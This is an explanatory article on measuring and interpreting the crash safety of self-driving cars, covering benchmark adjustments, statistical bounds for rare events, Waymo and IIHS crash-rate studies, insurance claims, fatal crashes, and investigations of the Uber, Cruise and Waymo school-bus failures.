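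In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 per million in the suburbs. They drive 20% of their miles downtown, so the citywide benchmark is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A robotaxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, so the benchmark adjusted for where it drives is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. If the fleet's rate is 2.0, it is 11% above the citywide benchmark but 41% below the adjusted one.

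The adjustment can also make the operator's record look worse. In San Francisco, the areas that one robotaxi company chose for early testing had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved towards denser districts, and human drivers on the same mix of streets would have crashed over 30% more often than the county average. Using the county average throughout would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers during early testing and understated it after the launch.

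Several differences remain unadjusted, mostly because nobody publishes the human mileage that an adjustment would need:

- **Time of day.** People crash more often per mile late at night. The traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its hours to theirs. If its cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low, and if they do less, it is too high.
- **Weather.** Waymo's current cities get little snow, so neither side of the comparison includes much of it. The results give little guidance for a city with hard winters. An operator that suspends service in a storm also avoids miles that some human drivers still cover.
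- **Vehicle age.** The human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. This seems to matter little: in an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 86% fewer than recent models.
- **Driver sobriety.** The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Researchers know roughly how many crashes drunk drivers have but not how many miles they drive.

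Sobriety is the most important of these for interpreting the result. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the "status quo", so the average local driver is the right comparison for a city official. A sober, careful person deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi needs a stricter comparison. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, has estimated crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, using studies of everyday driving to adjust the overall rate. If such a driver had half the average rate of airbag crashes, the 71% advantage in the worked example would fall to 42%. Half is an invented figure, but any realistic one would shrink the advantage.

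### When the count is zero

Deaths are rare enough that a fleet may not have had any. This doesn't make its death rate zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. With no events, the Poisson formula reduces to:

P(0) = e^(−λn)

Here λ is the true rate and n is the exposure. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so:

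λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three, and it works for any machine and any unit of exposure. If a model of robot mower has run for 30,000 hours without hurting anyone, its injury rate could still be as high as 1 per 10,000 hours. A weapon that picks the right target in all 60 test engagements could still be wrong up to 5% of the time. The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, about 3.7 ÷ n.

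The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the binomial version of the calculation, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but with so many miles the result is about the same. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

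The required distance rises as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) gives 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023, which would require about 238 million miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculate a rate of 1.20 for 2024, which would require about 250 million miles.

These distances apply only to a perfect record. At the 2016 benchmark, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. That estimate requires about 96 deaths, which would take such a fleet 8.8 billion miles.

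RAND also estimated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 SAE International paper, gives RAND's answer as 5 billion miles. The paper criticises this and similar estimates for relying on the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair for small counts, but it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which didn't need the approximation. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet 20% better than human drivers would have about 44 deaths on average, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well. A more serious problem is that a fleet that is exactly 20% better would pass the test only about half the time.

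Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also object to the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, while a robotaxi operator would count its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If fatal crashes involve more vehicles than deaths on average, the matching benchmark rate is higher and the required distance is shorter.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the public started riding. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026, but it still considers that too few to report deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries.

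Comparing rates of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that its rate was no worse. Most studies therefore count injuries and airbag deployments. But a 70% fall in minor injuries does not imply a 70% fall in deaths, because the two have partly different causes. A robotaxi that never speeds might reduce deaths by a larger percentage than minor injuries, or it might have a rare fault that does not affect minor injuries but kills someone every few hundred million miles.

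### Old miles and new software

All of these calculations treat a fleet's miles as interchangeable, but a software update can change how every car in the fleet drives overnight. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten software versions, the latest version accounts for only 27.5 million of them. Those miles alone are compatible with a death rate ten times that of human drivers.

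Pooling can also hide a deterioration or an improvement. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes in its first 80 million miles, a rate of 0.5 IPMM. An update then doubles the rate to 1.0 IPMM, and the fleet has 20 crashes in the next 20 million miles. The all-time rate rises only to 0.6 IPMM, even though the cars now crash twice as often as before.

Waymo bases most of its results on all its rider-only miles to date. It argues that splitting them would leave too few events for firm conclusions, and that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles dominate the total. Both points are reasonable, but the combined results still don't show how the current version performs. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues list several alternatives. A study can cover one software version, divide the miles into blocks of equal length, or use a rolling window that drops the oldest miles as new ones are added. They recommend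 choosing the window before looking at the data, since a researcher who tries every window will eventually find one that makes the results look good. Studying one version also requires deciding how big a change makes a new version, and companies make small changes constantly.

The same problem arises when a fleet moves to a new city. Software trained on wide, dry roads in Phoenix may do worse on steep, crowded streets, and adjusting the human benchmark for the new city doesn't show how the software will perform there. Insurers have to set a price before they know. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. More than 90% of the miles came from three of the four, and each area's miles were split among many software versions, leaving few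 for each version.

Jang's answer is partial pooling, an old actuarial technique. In its classical form, the estimate for a city is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average for all cities

The weight Z approaches 1 as the city accumulates miles. With a weight of 0.3, a city with a rate of 1.0 in a fleet that averages 0.5 would get an estimate of 0.65. Jang's model is more elaborate, but its weights have the same meaning. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities, so each city's estimate depended mostly on the other cities' data.

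Partial pooling predicted crashes far better than treating each city alone, so miles already driven in other cities clearly help somewhat in predicting crashes in a new one. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets. Four cities were too few to tell whether this helped, and Jang estimates that it would take about twelve.

### The RAVE checklist

An analyst has to make all of these choices before publishing a percentage, and each one can change the result by tens of percentage points. In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and the industry met in Washington to agree on good practice. They produced the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which has fifteen recommendations in three groups. The checklist is also meant to help readers judge the quality of studies, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for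 automation research* (2024).

| Group | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match the crash definitions, driving conditions and units on both sides; when in doubt, choose the assumption less favourable to the automated cars; prefer outcomes that anyone can measure directly; explain any corrections; state the uncertainty |
| Transparency | Name every data source; describe both sets of data; describe the fleet, where it drives and whether a person supervises it; give enough detail for others to repeat the work; state the limitations |
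| Interpretation | Build on earlier studies and justify the scope; ask a specific question; keep the conclusions within what the study can support; be careful about extending results from minor crashes to severe ones; give rates as incidents per mile |

The last recommendation matters because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. For example, one fleet might drive 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both beat people by 250,000 miles, but the first fleet has 1 crash per million miles against 1.33 for people, a reduction of 25%, and the second has 2 against 4, a reduction of 50%.

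It also helps to ask a specific question, such as whether a particular rider-only fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" leaves open which drivers, streets and crashes to compare. An answer to the specific question would not prove that the fleet prevents deaths or that another company's cars are safe.

The checklist requires researchers to match the units and deal with differences in crash reporting, but only recommends adjusting for differences in driving conditions. This is surprisingly lenient, given how much the choice of streets can change the result. Waymo and Cruise employees helped write the checklist, and it does not require authors to disclose who paid for a study or to release their data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later called for peer review, access to data for independent researchers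 and joint studies with outside partners.

Work has begun on an international standard that builds on the checklist. Most robotaxi companies could not meet it yet, because they have driven too few miles or publish too little data. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, their own employer, that had released enough data for a rigorous study.

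## How often self-driving cars crash

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on comparable city streets. Researchers funded by US insurers found almost the same proportion by a different method. Neither result covers freeways or shows whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths. Crash counts are available for the other operators, but without reliable rates.

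### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. The table shows incidents per million miles (IPMM), with Waymo's rate first and the human benchmark second.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Any injury | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 (−71%) | 0.30 / 1.32 (−77%) | 0.01 / 0.10 |
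| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 (−90%) | 0.32 / 1.93 (−84%) | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 (−65%) | 0.28 / 1.23 (−77%) | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 (−84%) | 0.24 / 2.32 (−90%) | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 (−87%) | 0.23 / 2.77 (−92%) | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 (−82%) | 0.29 / 1.61 (−82%) | 0.01 / 0.21 (−95%) |

Multiplying the rates by the miles gives about 182 injury crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 1,023. The serious-injury result depends on far fewer crashes: the published percentages imply about three, one in Phoenix and two in the Bay Area, compared with an expected 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper limit is about 85% below the expected number.

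Most of the variation between cities comes from the human drivers. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore doesn't mean that the cars drive best there, since their injury rate is lower in Phoenix, where the reduction is only 71%.

The totals cover years of changing software, but subtracting the figures in an earlier update gives a rough estimate of recent performance. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected over about 220 million miles through the end of March. By June the figure was 841. The additional 134 over roughly 50 million miles implies a reduction of a little over 80%, about the same as before.

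Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
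| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. It is not surprising that Waymo reduces these collisions less than other kinds, since software that never gets distracted should rarely hit the car in front but can do little about a distracted driver behind. Waymo's figures combine crashes where its car hits the one in front with crashes where it is hit from behind, so they don't show whether its cars cause rear-end collisions by braking oddly.

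### The insurers' recount

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were usable crashes on public roads involving automated driving systems (ADS).

The researchers then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the maybes to be cautious. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

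Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers read the narratives. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents among the 736 would have given Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have put it 88% below. Waymo's rate would have equaled the human rate at about 203 police-reportable crashes. For Waymo to have had that many, the researchers must have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they excluded, or 45%. An error that large seems unlikely, because the federal forms mentioned police involvement in only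 16% of the rejected incidents across all companies.

Teoh and colleagues counted only two-vehicle rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so chance could explain the difference. But the result does not support the idea that drivers rear-end Waymo's cars more often per mile than they rear-end one another.

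The results varied more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, by 3% in the preprint and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures for Austin are much more informative because they cover 21 million miles.

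San Francisco's results are harder to explain. Waymo (2025) points out that California police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, so human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS data fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco but only 29% around Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate. The comparison area probably matters too, because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself.

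### Why one study gives 68% and the other 82%

The 68% and 82% figures cover different sets of crashes. The 68% covers every crash that a person would probably report to the police, and nobody was hurt in at least 43 of Waymo's 64 such crashes. The 82% covers only crashes with a reported injury or, in Waymo's separate airbag comparison, an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.49, a reduction of 81%. The reduction was 63% for crashes without injuries.

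The 81% and 82% figures are close, but they come from different injury rates. Waymo's published rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times the corresponding IIHS rates. Waymo counts some minor complaints that the IIHS researchers would have rejected, and it raises the human benchmark to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The effects of these choices roughly cancel out overall, but not in every city.

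In San Francisco, Waymo's human injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.87. Waymo's latest injury rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but would be 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Waymo's benchmark is adjusted to match its streets more closely, so 90% may well be nearer the truth, but it depends heavily on that adjustment.

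### Insurance claims

Liability claims are a third way to compare crashes, and they don't depend on police reports. People file them to seek compensation from the insured party for damage or injury, so claims also reflect responsibility more closely than a count of every crash does.

Waymo and Swiss Re first compared claims over 3.8 million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles for Waymo, 76% lower than the 3.26 for human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo had no bodily-injury claims. According to the paper, a weakness of the human baseline is that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers had travelled.

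A second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports an 88% reduction in property-damage claims and a 92% reduction in bodily-injury claims. The reduction in bodily-injury claims was 90% when the comparison included only newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

The mileage estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, although the criticism of them is fair. If people had driven twice as far as estimated, their claim rate would be half as high, and the reduction in property-damage claims would fall from 88% to 76%. Waymo's co-authorship is a more persistent problem, because outsiders cannot download the insurance claims to check the results, as they can with federal crash reports.

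### Deaths

News and federal reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, though there may be others.

The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit six others at an intersection, killing one person and a dog, according to Arash Law's *One Person, Dog Killed In Speeding-Related Multi-Vehicle Collision Involving Waymo Robotaxi* (2025), a law firm's summary of the police account. The crash report published by NHTSA lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

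On 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit it from behind and fell into the road, according to the report in the NHTSA file. A second car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) recounts.

The third crash was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In the headline, the man hits the Waymo, but in the accompanying video's title, the Waymo strikes him, so the Waymo's part in his death is less clear than in the other two cases.

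In none of these accounts does a Waymo start the fatal sequence. A Waymo also did not start a severe crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which an oncoming vehicle travelling at speed hit one of two stopped Waymos. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) reports life-threatening injuries to one person but no death. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a safety operator on board, so its miles were not rider-only.

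The IIHS data allow a rough comparison of fatal crash rates. Human drivers in that study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. They were involved in two, in San Francisco and Tempe, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and in another city. Chance could explain the difference, because the exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2. The expected six may also be too high, because the human figures include faster suburban roads.

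Waymo's cars have probably started no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. This upper bound is loose, and it shows little without a comparable estimate of how often human drivers start fatal crashes.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and simulating old crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

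### Operators without usable mileage

The IIHS study lists 53 crashes involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ten of them possibly police-reportable. Zoox's mileage is not public, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. At least nine of the ten happened with a human supervisor in the vehicle, so they indicate little about how the cars drive alone. Cruise had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, and the study could not calculate a rate for it either.

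Baidu has announced total rides and distance for Apollo Go, its large robotaxi service in China, but China has no public equivalent of the US federal crash file. Without individual crash reports, outsiders cannot check which incidents the company counts or compare them with similar crashes involving human drivers.

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. That employee could stop the car, so combining these miles with rider-only miles would hide how often the employee prevented a crash. In some of the crashes Tesla reported, remote staff had taken control before impact. A useful crash rate would need separate mileage for driving with an employee on board, without one, and under remote control, by city and by month.

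Tesla's better-known safety claims are about its driver-assistance features. For years it has published the average distance between crashes for cars using these features and compared it with a US average that is several times worse. IIHS treats driver assistance as a separate kind of risk, because supervising it is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together.

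Critics also object to comparing these features with the national average, because drivers tend to use them on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, while the average includes city streets. Suppose people have 0.4 airbag crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.6 on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on freeways. Their average rate is 1.24. A feature that has no effect on safety but is used on freeways for 90% of its miles would have a rate of 0.52, which would make it appear 58% safer.

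Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners are not typical of all drivers. When transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, most or all of the apparent safety advantage disappeared. People can also switch Tesla's features off when the road gets difficult, which leaves the hardest miles to human drivers. The published averages therefore can't establish that the features prevent crashes, though none of this shows that they are dangerous.

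### Objections to the Waymo figures

One concern is that Waymo's employees produced most of the evidence, including two especially important peer-reviewed papers. The first found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. Peer review can catch a faulty method, but reviewers normally cannot check whether a company recorded every mile and crash correctly.

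The IIHS study is the best reply to this concern, although it is not fully independent because it uses Waymo's mileage. The cars would only match human drivers if they had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million, and an error that large would be hard to explain as a bookkeeping mistake. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, has praised the consistency of Waymo's results across cities, but her comment appeared in a Waymo announcement, so it is weaker evidence than the IIHS recount.

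Others suspect that Waymo chooses easy roads. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The gap is large even though the speed limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Lower speeds should mean fewer severe injuries. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Waymo's own location-weighted comparison adjusts for these differences better, but it cannot fully match speed or time of day, so easier conditions may explain part of the reduction.

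Another objection, made in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that the average human driver is too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a robotaxi "safe". But the gap is large enough to leave room for a stricter standard. To match Waymo's airbag crash rate, a careful driver would have to crash about one-fifth or one-sixth as often as the average driver, which some people may do.

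Waymo's injury count is also lower because some of its cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo. If all 64 had caused injuries as often as the crashes with passengers did, the number of injury crashes would rise from 21 to about 29, including cases with unknown injuries. Human drivers would have had about 84 injury crashes over the same distance, so the reduction would shrink from 75% to 65%. Waymo replies that empty seats don't affect whether its airbags deploy, and its reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%.

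Robotaxis could still cause more crashes overall if they added enough traffic. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that threshold is too low. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human mile.

The objection about freeways is harder to answer because Waymo's published comparison excludes them. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, then paused the service in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

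On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered another freeway construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too. It said the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rate.

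## How self-driving cars fail

Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus while children are boarding. Investigators reconstruct individual incidents, both crashes and failures like this one, from the car's logs and video to find out what went wrong. They tend to choose severe or unusual incidents, so their reports can't show how common each failure is.

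### Predicting where a pedestrian will go

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber had installed its own experimental ADS in the car, a Volvo SUV, and a paid operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, obtained the software's log. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

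| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
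| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no faults during the trip, but the software failed to predict her movement correctly. It calculated an object's path partly from its previous positions, but discarded them whenever it changed the object's label, as it did repeatedly while Herzberg was crossing the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

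The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called "action suppression", for any hazard that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes faster than a set limit. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

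By a rough calculation, a car at that speed could still have stopped within those limits in about 140 feet, so a correct prediction a little over two seconds before impact would have been enough. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software's label, a bicycle, was nearly correct, but the path it predicted was wrong.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

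The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one continuous stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

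NTSB also blamed Uber for the conditions in which she stopped watching. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works, a tendency that NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

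Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them. From those totals alone, someone might have concluded that the main danger was other people's driving.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as it can even when a collision is unavoidable. It also restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This shows that Uber fixed the known fault, but it is weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what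 it had to recognise in this case.

### What the car does after a collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. The more serious software failure came next, when the Cruise car drove forward about 20 feet, at up to about 7 or 8 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

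Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars, because a robotaxi that stays in the lane blocks traffic and may cause a second crash. But the software must first rule out that someone is under the car. One of the cameras showed the woman's legs from the first impact to the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

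Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023 and changed it so a car would stay put after a collision like this one. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles by then. At those rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision, so a clean test record would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent.

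The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed video to officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in some meetings. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone.

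Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

The omission matters to anyone who uses crash reports to work out causes. The early reports correctly indicated that, in the first impact, another driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi that had almost no time to react. But the software alone caused the second part, which was visible only in video that Cruise controlled, so even a careful reader of the reports would have missed it.

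### School buses and the remote assistant

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained this in a software recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but the designers had failed to make sure that staying still for a school bus took precedence.

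The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus that still had its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to be brought in because they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

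Outsiders found many of the incidents. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district then documented 19 illegal passes of school buses. In one, the car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other cases, given how many miles the fleet was driving. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could count incidents that would have gone unnoticed without them.

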